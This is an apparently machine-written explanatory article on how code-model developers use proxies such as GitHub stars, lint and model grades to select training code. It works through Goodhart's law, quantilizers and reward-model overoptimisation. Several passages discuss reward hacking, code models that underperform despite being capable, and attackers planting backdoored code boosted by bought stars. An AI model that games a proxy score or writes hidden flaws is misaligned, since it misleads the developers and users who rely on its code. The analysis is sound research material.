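# Popularity and style signals as stand-ins for correctness in training code models

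## Imitation, quality signals and what counts as correct code

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Its developers train it on large collections of published source code, much of it from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Some of that code is excellent, much is mediocre, and some is wrong. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of lines by hand, so developers use quality signals, which are properties of a file or project that software can measure easily, such as how many users have bookmarked the project with a star or whether the code follows a style guide. Each signal is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what matters, which is usually that the code works and that attackers cannot turn it against the people who run it. Each signal has to be tested separately to find out whether it tracks those properties closely enough to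 train on.

### Learning to predict human code

Software cuts each training file into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. At each point in the file, the model uses the preceding tokens to output a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the human author wrote more probable. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022) describes this left-to-right scheme as highly useful for generating programs. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity that training maximises as the log-likelihood of the training documents, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token based on everything before it. To get new code, a user supplies an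 opening stretch of text, called the prompt, and the system draws one token after another from the predicted probabilities.

That sum does not depend on whether the program runs, and each token of a function that returns the wrong answer counts as much as each token of a correct one. The usual data cleaning does little to change this. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data for Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The team gathered 179 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories (project folders with their histories). They then removed files that looked machine-generated, had extremely long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. These checks remove junk but do not catch an off-by-one error.

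One would therefore expect a code model to make the mistakes that programmers typically make, and it does. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested Codex on single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, report that this earlier work found the buggy line almost twice as likely as the fix. To see how much of this is plain copying, they searched a large public training corpus for both versions of 16,899 pairs of a bug and its fix. In 67 per cent of pairs, neither version appeared. Where only one did, it was the fix about twice as often as the bug. Even so, the open models they tested wrote the buggy line more often than the fix in every group, including the pairs where only the fix was in the training data. Having the bug in the data strengthened this tendency, and having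 the fix there weakened it only slightly.

Memorisation is therefore only part of the explanation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are "natural" code, mistakes that many programmers make and that had already got past testing and review once, which is also why they ended up in a collection of bugs. The collection may therefore overstate models' general tendency to produce buggy code, but it still illustrates that imitation rewards the likely line.

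### The buggy-prompt experiment

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex imitates the quality of the code in its prompt and so writes worse code after buggy examples. They took 30 short programming problems and wrote a subtly buggy solution for each, meaning code that runs, often without errors, but gives a wrong answer. They then asked Codex to solve a new problem after three correct solutions, three subtly buggy ones, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and this gap widened as the models grew larger. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap.

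The paper interprets the result as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model can do what the user wants but does something else. The same model produced better code when the prompt contained correct examples, so it was capable of doing better. The paper also considers another possible explanation, that the buggy prompt was so unlike the training data that it confused the model. It judges this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains a lot of poor code and the bugs were designed to be of a common kind. The widening gap also fits the alignment interpretation. If files with one bug tend to contain others, a model that predicts better will also be better at continuing buggy code with more bugs.

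Codex has long been superseded, and developers now follow the prediction stage with further training that rewards working code, but the effect has persisted in one form or another. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) flipped a single operator in a half-written solution, for instance from a plus to a minus, and the share of one open model's completions that passed the tests fell from 54.9 to 3.1 per cent. With no half-written solution, the model managed 9.3 per cent. This test was harsher than the one Codex faced, because the model had to build on the flawed lines themselves. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), which tested models on adapting existing code to a new setting, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at the first attempt on 53.2 per cent of tasks when the code had bugs and 68.7 per cent when it did not. In *Comment Traps*,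 Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed defective code inside comments, which the computer skips, and two commercial assistants produced more defects nearby. Telling the assistants to ignore the commented-out code cut the defects by no more than 21.84 per cent.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on current coding agents, which are models with tools for opening, editing and running a project's files. The researchers removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and had each agent rewrite it, once with similar code elsewhere in the project made safe and once with that code made unsafe. All five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced fewer secure implementations when the similar code was unsafe. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from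 91 to 42 per cent. When the neighbouring code was an unrelated web application that the task did not require, the average drop was only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring code. Warnings in the prompt reduced the copying but did not stop it. As with Codex, lack of ability did not explain most of the failures, since the agents identified the flaw 69.9 per cent of the time when asked to review their own vulnerable code.

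So later models still do it, at least on security. The C and C++ result does not extend to ordinary wrong answers, because for those languages Sun and colleagues counted any code that compiled within the project as functionally acceptable.

### Three meanings of "good code"

That caveat depends on the distinction between correctness, security and maintainability, which discussions of code quality often blur. Code is correct if it does what its specification or its user requires on all relevant inputs. It is secure if hostile input or misuse cannot make it do harm. It is maintainable if other programmers can understand and change it without undue effort. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 also treats maintainability and security as separate categories. Code can easily have one of these properties without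 the others. A login page can pass every functional test but store passwords in plain text, and a correct and secure program can be hard to maintain because it repeats the same forty lines in a dozen places.

Researchers measure correctness by running the code against tests. An older approach compared the text of the output with a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem provides the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests check the model's code. HumanEval is usually used with MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), and both are easy by present standards. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021),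 introduced MBPP, which the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes as roughly 1,000 crowd-sourced Python problems at the level of a beginning programmer.

Scores on these sets come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes a problem's tests. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number n of solutions, count the c that pass, and compute

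pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a random handful of k solutions contains no success. If three of ten solutions pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The score for the whole set is the average over its problems. The choice of k matters a great deal: the largest Codex model scored 28.8 per cent at k = 1 and 72.3 per cent at k = 100. A programmer who sees a single suggestion gets something like pass@1, since pass@100 assumes that someone can pick out the one that works.

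Passing tests is also a proxy for correctness, though a much closer one than a star count. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, a 2023 evaluation that extended HumanEval's tests, found that scores fell for nearly every model and setting, by as much as 28.9 per cent at pass@100. They fell because some programs that had passed were wrong on inputs the original tests didn't cover.

Ordinary tests try the inputs that a well-meaning user would supply, so measuring security requires other methods. Huang and colleagues used the static analyser CodeQL, which examines code without running it, to find known patterns of weakness. Sun and colleagues attacked web applications with inputs designed to pull records out of a database or read files outside the permitted folder, and recorded a vulnerability whenever an attack succeeded. Code that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable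 to others, so measured security is an upper bound on actual security.

Maintainability is the hardest to define, and it is mostly measured by counting features of the code's text. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) lists several such measures, including the duplication rate and cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Analysers also count "code smells", surface patterns that suggest deeper problems, and convert them into technical debt, an estimate of the work needed to fix them. All of these counts can be made without running the program, and code with low counts can still produce wrong answers.

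### The signals and their four routes into a model

As remedies, Chen and colleagues proposed that developers either remove buggy and insecure code from the training data or label the data by quality and ask for the "high quality" label when using the model. Either remedy requires a way to sort code when there is too much of it for human review or thorough testing.

Most of this sorting relies on five kinds of signal. The first and most convenient is GitHub stars. Xu and colleagues built their training set from repositories with at least 50 of them. The second is lint, the automatic checking of source code for style violations and suspicious patterns. Korbak and colleagues used it to count departures from PEP 8, the Python style guide. The third is comments, docstrings and readable names, which tell human readers what code is for. The fourth is tests. The weak form of this signal requires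 only that a project has some, while the strong form requires the code to pass them. The fifth is a grade from another model that reads the code. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used a language model to score files from 0 to 10, then trained a smaller model on those scores so that it could grade all of the project's GitHub data.

A signal can enter a model by four routes:

- **Filtering** keeps only the files whose signal passes a threshold. The *Seed-Coder* team dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth.
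- **Weighting** keeps the files and lets better-scoring ones count for more. Korbak and colleagues tried a version that multiplies each segment's contribution to training by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Repetition is a cruder way to the same end: the makers of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) passed over their curated human code three times in the first phase of training, and over synthetic variants of it twice.
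- **Control tokens** are labels that developers place before the code during training, so that the model learns what tends to follow each label. At generation time the user, or the system on the user's behalf, supplies the favourable one. For *StarCoder* (2023) the label was a star count in one of five buckets, from 0 to more than 1,000, and the developers attached it to a random fifth of files so that the model would also work without it.
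- **Prompts** leave the model as it is. A user asks for secure or well-written code, or shows some, and relies on associations that training has already put in place.

The first three change what the model learns, and control tokens also require a choice at generation time.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it to select or optimise. For code, the worry is that the harder developers select for stars, clean lint or high grades, the less reliably those signals indicate working software.

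### Two ways to write a median

A small invented case shows how the connection can fail. The median of a list of numbers is its middle value once the list is in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Here is a tidy function for it:

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
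```

And here is an untidy one:

```python
def m(l):
  l=sorted(l);n=len(l)
  return (l[(n-1)//2]+l[n//2])/2
```

The tidy function sorts the list and returns the item at position `len(values) // 2`. Python counts positions from zero, so for [1, 2, 3, 4] this is position 2, and the function returns 3. The correct median is 2.5, which the untidy function returns by averaging the items at positions 1 and 2. For a list of odd length, the untidy function's two positions are the same, so both functions return the middle value.

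| Signal | Which function it favours |
|---|---|
| Stars | Neither, if both sit in one repository; otherwise the one in the more popular repository |
| Lint | The wrong one: the other has two-space indentation, a semicolon, missing spaces and a variable called `l` |
| Comments and names | The wrong one |
| Presence of tests | Whichever happens to have a test file |
| Test results | Neither, if every test list has odd length; the right one, once a test includes a list such as [1, 2, 3, 4] |
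| Score from a model | Uncertain: the right one if the grader works through an even-length list, probably the wrong one if it goes by appearance |

A developer who filters on lint could keep the wrong function and discard the right one. With control tokens, the wrong function would go into training under the "good" label. Lint is still a fair signal of maintainability, since the tidy version is easier to read and, once somebody notices the error, easier to repair. But lint doesn't check whether the function handles lists of even length correctly. A single test with four numbers would expose the error, if someone had written one.

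## How selecting on a quality signal changes the code a model writes

Lint rates the incorrect median function higher, but one pair of functions is little evidence about linting in general. Across thousands of files, clean code may be correct somewhat more often than messy code, so a developer who selects clean code would also get more correct code. Elementary probability shows how much more, and which causes of a signal a model can imitate.

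### The reweighting formula

Suppose a developer has trained a model with control tokens, and a user supplies a task (the whole prompt) together with the favourable label. An ideal model, one that had learned its training data's probabilities exactly, would write each possible piece of code as often as it occurs among labelled answers to that task. There are two ways to write the chance that a piece of code and the signal occur together: p(code | task) × P(signal | task, code), or P(signal | task) × p(code | task, signal). Setting them equal and dividing gives

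p(code | task, signal) = p(code | task) × P(signal | task, code) / P(signal | task).

This is Bayes' rule. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) states the same relation for a "good" label and treats several training methods as ways of approximating it. The rule takes the model's original probability of writing each version of the code and multiplies it by how often that version has the signal, relative to the average version. If versions with a docstring have the signal 60 per cent of the time and the average version has it 40 per cent of the time, the docstring versions become one and a half times as likely. Filtering follows the same rule within a task, since a filter multiplies the probability of acceptable code by one and of everything else by zero, then rescales.

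The multiplying factor depends only on the task and the text of the code. Suppose two teams publish an identical sorting function, and one of them advertises it well and collects a thousand stars. The training data then contains the same text with a high label and a low one, and the factor for that text is an average of the two. Asking for the high label therefore cannot produce better-advertised code. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this pattern an ignored additional cause, where the measure depends partly on the goal and partly on something else that acts as noise. Marketing may still leave traces in a file that the model can imitate, such as a banner or a list of sponsors.

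Every term in the formula also holds the task fixed, so a correlation across the whole of GitHub may not help a user at all. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of files from payment libraries and from student homework. Of the payment files, 90 per cent are correct and 80 per cent are starred. Of the homework files, 50 per cent are correct and 20 per cent are starred. Within each group, stars and correctness are unrelated, but across the whole dataset 82 per cent of starred files are correct, compared with 58 per cent of the rest. Someone whose prompt is plainly a homework exercise still gets correct code half the time, with or without the label.

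In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a shared cause drives both the measure and the goal, each with its own noise, and the two are uncorrelated once the cause is fixed. For code, the shared cause might be the programmer's skill. If the prompt gives no hint of that skill, asking for the quality signal shifts the output towards skilled programmers' code, and correctness rises. A prompt with five hundred lines of existing code already reveals a good deal about its author, so the signal should add less.

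### A count of 1,000 files

Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions to one task are correct, and 60 per cent of the correct solutions and 50 per cent of the incorrect ones pass the linter without warnings.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint-clean | 420 | 150 | 570 |
| Not clean | 280 | 150 | 430 |
| All files | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Selecting the clean files raises correctness from 70 per cent to 420/570, or 73.7 per cent, and cleanliness from 57 per cent to 100. In the formula, the share of correct code is multiplied by 0.60/0.57, about 1.05, and the share of incorrect code by 0.50/0.57, about 0.88. A developer who measures style would find no unclean files left, but the share of wrong files would fall by only about an eighth.

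Before the selection, cleanliness was a modest clue to correctness, because 73.7 per cent of clean files were correct against 65.1 per cent of the others. After it, every file is clean, so cleanliness no longer helps a reader tell which files are correct. This is a case of Goodhart's law, though a very mild one, because correctness still went up.

How much selection helps depends on the ratio of the rates at which it keeps correct and incorrect files. Here those rates are 60 and 50 per cent, so the ratio is 1.2. Selection multiplies the odds that a file is correct by that ratio, from 7:3 to 8.4:3. A set of tests that every correct file passes, but only a tenth of incorrect files do, has a ratio of 10. Selecting with those tests would leave 730 files, of which 96 per cent are correct.

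### Traits that vary by degree

Many signals are scores rather than yes-or-no marks. Suppose that a score and the traits it reflects follow a normal distribution, and a developer keeps the top 10 per cent of files by score. Those files average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score. The average of each trait rises by 1.755 standard deviations times the trait's correlation with the score. A trait with a correlation of 0.2 gains about 0.35 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.8 gains about 1.40.

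If the first trait is correctness and the second is tidiness, the selected code gains four times as much in tidiness as in correctness. Correctness could be measured as the share of a thorough test suite that a file passes. Keeping only the top 1 per cent raises correctness by 0.53 standard deviations and tidiness by 2.13. The ratio is the same, but the gap between the two gains grows from 1.05 standard deviations to 1.60.

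The score also becomes less informative among the files that remain. Scores within the top tenth differ little, so the correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.08. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that for normal distributions this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, although the goal keeps rising, a case they call benign. Their result on the rising goal assumes that the goal varies more than the error in the measure, which is untrue of a signal with a correlation of only 0.2.

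A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, covers the weak case, provided the error is normal and independent of the goal. Of every extra point on the proxy, the goal receives the share

Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. For a correlation of 0.2 the share is 4 per cent, and for 0.8 it is 64 per cent. Both are positive, so under these assumptions harder selection never makes correctness worse. It just wastes most of the effort. For correctness to fall, one of the assumptions has to fail.

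### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the possible failures into four kinds, which often occur together.

In regressional failure, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The file count and the bell curve are both examples. The files with the best lint scores come partly from careful programmers and partly from careless ones who ran an automatic formatter. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this happens with every inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes it as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it accordingly.

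Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between the signal and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary files, more comments may go with more care, but the files with the highest share of comments are pages of disabled code, licence texts, and tutorials with three lines of code. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version in which the measure was always an approximation, good enough within the range it was fitted to. For example, a quality scorer that learned from short functions to treat length as a sign of thoroughness would be unreliable on a function of two thousand lines.

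Causal failure happens when someone changes the signal directly instead of selecting by it. A developer could run an automatic formatter over all 1,000 files in the count. Every file would become lint-clean, but correctness would stay at 70 per cent because no function would return a different result. Selecting files that were already clean had raised correctness by 3.7 points. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of manipulation to a teacher altering grades, which does not change what the pupils have learned.

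Adversarial failure happens when other people know about the measure and have their own aims. An attacker who expects AI companies to train on tidy, popular code can publish tidy code with a hidden vulnerability and buy stars for it. A badly chosen incentive is enough to cause a milder version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A manager who rewards programmers for the number of tests they write will get tests that check nothing, and a model's developer can then infer less about any project from the presence of tests.

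### Why conditioning is milder than optimising

Conditioning on a signal, whether by filter or by label, has a built-in limit. Code that is both wrong and carries the signal cannot be more common than wrong code as a whole. Dividing both by the frequency of the signal gives

P(wrong | signal) ≤ P(wrong) / P(signal).

A developer who keeps the top 10 per cent can therefore make any fault at most ten times as common. If one solution in 100,000 contains a hidden back door, at most one in 10,000 will contain it after selection. The limit is of little use for ordinary mistakes. In the count, it allows up to 52.6 per cent of the clean files to be wrong, when 26.3 per cent actually are. If the error rate is 30 per cent and one file in ten carries the signal, it allows every selected file to be wrong. The limit also applies to each task separately, so where only one answer in a hundred carries the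 label, a fault could become a hundred times as common.

The idea has a history in AI safety. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", a design for systems that must tolerate errors in their goals. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a version that ranks human demonstrations by a proxy score and imitates a random one from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the demonstrations.

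Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed score. In all three, they did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximise the flawed score. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but in the other two settings the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that a trained system only approximates the selected distribution, so the guarantee may not fully carry over. Similarly, a code model that recognises docstrings more easily than off-by-one errors could reproduce all of the selected code's shift in appearance but only part of its shift in correctness.

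An optimiser looks for the highest score, however rare the output that earns it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes the difference plain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supposes that a model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Usual probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
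| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the usual probabilities, the proxy looks sound because it correlates positively with acceptability, and average acceptability is 0.74. Keeping the top 51 per cent of outputs by proxy score leaves only A and C and raises average acceptability to 0.88. C's share grows from 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent, the most the limit allows. A pure optimiser of the proxy produces only C, so its average acceptability is 0.40.

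C is an example of a wider pattern. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that correlate with quality.

### How repeated selection removes the limit

A developer can train a model on the top-scoring tenth of files, have it generate new ones, keep the top tenth of those, and train again. Each round of selection can make a fault up to ten times as common, so three rounds can make it up to 1,000 times as common. A graded score always leaves another top tenth to select, but a yes-or-no signal offers some protection because once every file is lint-clean, selecting again changes nothing.

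*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop in which a person sees K outputs and picks one, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked, and the developer retrains the model on the picks. One round multiplies the probability of any output by less than K. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability by e^score and then rescales, so t rounds multiply it by e^(t × score) before rescaling.

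Under this rule, the average acceptability of the three outputs above rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 after 30 rounds. By round 200 it has dropped to 0.55, with C making up 69 per cent of the output, and it continues to fall toward 0.40. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in general the loop converges on the highest-scoring outputs the original model could produce, and that variation in the scores disappears. Mixing real data back in at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original.

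Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training strengthens those that score well, reaches the same place more directly. Korbak shows that if the score is all that counts, the best strategy puts all the probability on the top-scoring output. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The ideal result is then

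p(code | task) × e^(score/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z rescales the total to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this an exponential tilt of the original model. By the result of Ferbach and colleagues, t rounds of picking from a large number of outputs are equivalent to β = 1/t.

The reweighting formula is a special case of the tilt in which the score is the logarithm of P(signal | task, code) and β is 1. When β is one tenth, the factor becomes the tenth power of that probability, as though the code had to receive the signal in ten independent trials. As the penalty weakens further and β approaches zero, the exponent increases without bound, so the growth of a fault no longer has a fixed limit.

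Experiments show the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues let one large scoring model play the part of the truth, trained smaller scorers on its judgements, and optimised a language model against the smaller scorers. The true score went up and then came down. They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. For best-of-n the true score followed the curve

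d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each scorer. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. Best-of-n stays near the original model, and even n = 1,000 gives a divergence of only about 5.9. In reinforcement learning each step starts from the model the previous step left behind, and the divergence grows far larger. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal failure. It was less severe with larger scorers.

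Those experiments used general instructions and models of the GPT-3 generation. Recent work with newer models, on prompts that include code, adds a limit set by the data behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified setting with normally distributed quality, that the true gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

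Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is now the permitted divergence, M is the number of human comparisons that trained the scorer, and p is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. A law of this form closely fitted the measurements, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a scorer with more data, because doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

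The harm from over-optimising a quality score depends on how often the scorer makes enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that when the tail is heavy enough, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even under a KL penalty for diverging from it. When the tail is light, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the true result. The scoring models measured in that paper appeared to have light tails.

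Both analyses are only partly reassuring, because they assume that the error is independent of the goal. In the three-output example, no value exceeds 1, so no error is enormous, but optimisation still ends with the worst output because the proxy overrates it. A scorer that overrates polished but wrong code would have the same flaw.

### What filtering throws away, and when a weak signal helps

Within a single task, an ideal filter and an ideal label lead to the same distribution of code, but filtering leaves less data to learn it from. Filtering the 1,000 files on lint discards 430 of them, including 280 correct ones. Korbak and colleagues repeated the documents that survived their filter to fill a fixed training budget; doing the same here, with 57 per cent of files kept, would make each file appear about 1.75 times as often. Conditional training labels the 430 files "bad" but keeps them,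 so the model can still learn syntax, the names of library functions and the range of problems people solve from them. A filter also changes the mix of tasks. A star filter on the payment and homework files would leave four payment files for every homework file, so the model would get less training on homework problems.

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering, which discards training data, reduces general ability more than the other methods do. Korbak and colleagues compared the methods on small models (124 million parameters) with three aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information and following Python style. For the last two, filtering moved the model's output furthest from that of a much stronger model, which they took as a sign of lost ability. On the HumanEval problems, however, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training at pass@100, and conditional training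 fell short. Evidently, lost data is not the only thing that affects general ability, at least in models this small.

A weak signal is still worth using when it correlates positively with correctness within the task, code is plentiful enough that discarding files does little harm, and the selection is gentle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the last condition with a formal result it calls Goldilocks' law: however little information a proxy can carry about the true goal, some proxy improves results if the optimiser is constrained enough, but a sufficiently capable optimiser would do better to ignore that proxy.

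Gentle selection can also mean removing only the worst files. If the score and a trait follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, dropping the bottom tenth by score raises the trait's average by only 0.04 standard deviations. The gain may be larger in real data. If the bottom tenth consists largely of broken fragments and machine output, a score that barely distinguishes good code from very good code can still identify those files.

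Weak signals can also combine into a stronger one. Suppose a developer has five, each present on 60 per cent of correct files and 50 per cent of incorrect ones, and each independent of the others once correctness is known. Each signal required multiplies the odds of correctness by 1.2, so requiring all five raises the share of correct files from 70 to 85 per cent, though only 64 of the 1,000 files remain. Independent signals are hard to find, however. Clean lint, comments and readable names all tend to come from the same tidy habits, so requiring all three may add little to requiring one.

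## GitHub stars and other repository-level signals

Stars, download counts and security scores describe a whole repository, so every file in it gets the same value. A web framework with 40,000 stars may contain a carefully reviewed core, half-finished examples and a script copied from another project, and all of them get the same star count. These signals can help select training code only if good files tend to be concentrated in certain repositories and the signals identify those repositories.

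### What a star records

Any GitHub user can star a public repository with one click, without running the software or reading its code. For *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked the most recent person to star each of 4,370 popular repositories why they had done so, and received 791 replies. Of these respondents, 52.5 per cent said they starred the project because they liked it, 51.1 per cent because they wanted to find it again later, and 36.7 per cent because they were using it or had used it. Many gave more than one reason. People who had used a project would probably have noticed if it kept crashing. The others, such as the respondent who starred a repository "because it looks nice", may have had little to go on beyond its description and reputation.

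Developers still rely on star counts. When Borges and Valente asked whether they considered stars before using or contributing to a project, 73 per cent said yes. About a quarter of those said stars strongly influenced their decision, and a slightly larger group weighed them alongside factors such as documentation and recent activity. Stars therefore attract users, some of whom add their own stars, so part of a high count may reflect an early lead.

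Borges and Valente also compared stars with other public metrics for the 5,000 repositories with the most stars in January 2017. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Compared with stars | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Forks (copies that other users make, often to modify the project) | 0.56 |
| Contributors | 0.50 |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 0.44 |
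| Age | 0.05 |

More people have looked at code with many contributors, which is some reason to expect fewer obvious mistakes. But forks, contributors and commits measure size, activity and attention, and a large, active, popular project can still produce wrong results. The correlations also have large exceptions, such as a repository with 16,017 stars and one listed contributor. The least popular project in the sample had 1,596 stars, so the correlations describe differences among famous projects. They provide little evidence about the difference between no stars and five, where developers have set the threshold in training experiments.

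Some of the variation in stars has nothing to do with quality. The source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. About one in twelve of the 5,000 repositories held tutorials, books or lists of links, with little or no software. Half of the projects that number their releases in the standard way gained stars at least 49 per cent faster in the week after a major release than in other weeks, presumably because releases attract attention. Borges and Valente warn that choosing projects by stars may favour well-marketed projects over well-engineered ones.

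### Bought stars

Some stars don't reflect anyone's opinion of a repository because they were bought from merchants, usually in batches of 50 or 100, or traded on exchange sites. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such stars among the 326 million in a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024.

Their program, StarScout, searches for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, where each repository gets stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. A merchant who promises to deliver stars quickly from a limited stock of accounts can hardly avoid producing one of these patterns.

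StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes, a little under 2 per cent of the total. Fake accounts also star legitimate projects as cover, so He and colleagues applied a stricter test to identify repositories with fake-star campaigns. A repository had to receive more than 50 suspected stars in at least one month, and these had to make up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed a tenth of all the stars the repository had ever received. 18,617 repositories met these conditions.

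The evidence is statistical, and some of these projects may be innocent, but two checks support the method. StarScout found 81 per cent of the 847 repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had documented. By January 2025, 90 per cent of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

Most of the vanished repositories had names that offered pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably disguised malware. Of the several hundred surviving repositories that the researchers sorted by hand, 22.6 per cent were spam or malware, 16.6 per cent were AI projects and 13.1 per cent were blockchain projects. Few of the campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects, and 229 had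 links from public package collections.

For training data, the worrying repositories are the ones that would pass an automated filter. One repository in the study was presented as a blockchain application but contained code to steal cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and would have passed the 50-star threshold that Xu and colleagues used for their training set. This would be an adversarial Goodhart failure, even though the attacker was trying to fool people and wasn't thinking about training data.

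Fake-star campaigns began to grow in 2022 and surged in 2024. At their peak, in July 2024, repositories with such campaigns made up 16.7 per cent of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. The main experiments on training with stars used code collected before the surge, so bought stars probably explain little of their results. Newer datasets are more exposed, although most campaign repositories would have to be collected quickly, since 84 per cent of them showed less than ten days of activity. StarScout's 50-star minimum also excludes smaller cases, so a programmer who asks five friends for a star escapes detection and still passes a five-star filter.

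### Security scores and reported vulnerabilities

It is hard to tell from public records whether well-regarded projects are more secure. Two studies of the same security score reached opposite conclusions, for reasons that also apply to stars.

Scorecard, a tool from an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), runs up to 18 automatic checks on a GitHub repository, such as whether someone reviews changes before they go in, whether the project is still active and whether it has published a security policy. Each check gives a mark from 0 to 10, and the overall score is a weighted average. Stars are not among the checks, but like stars, the score is easy to collect, applies to the whole repository and mostly doesn't describe the code itself.

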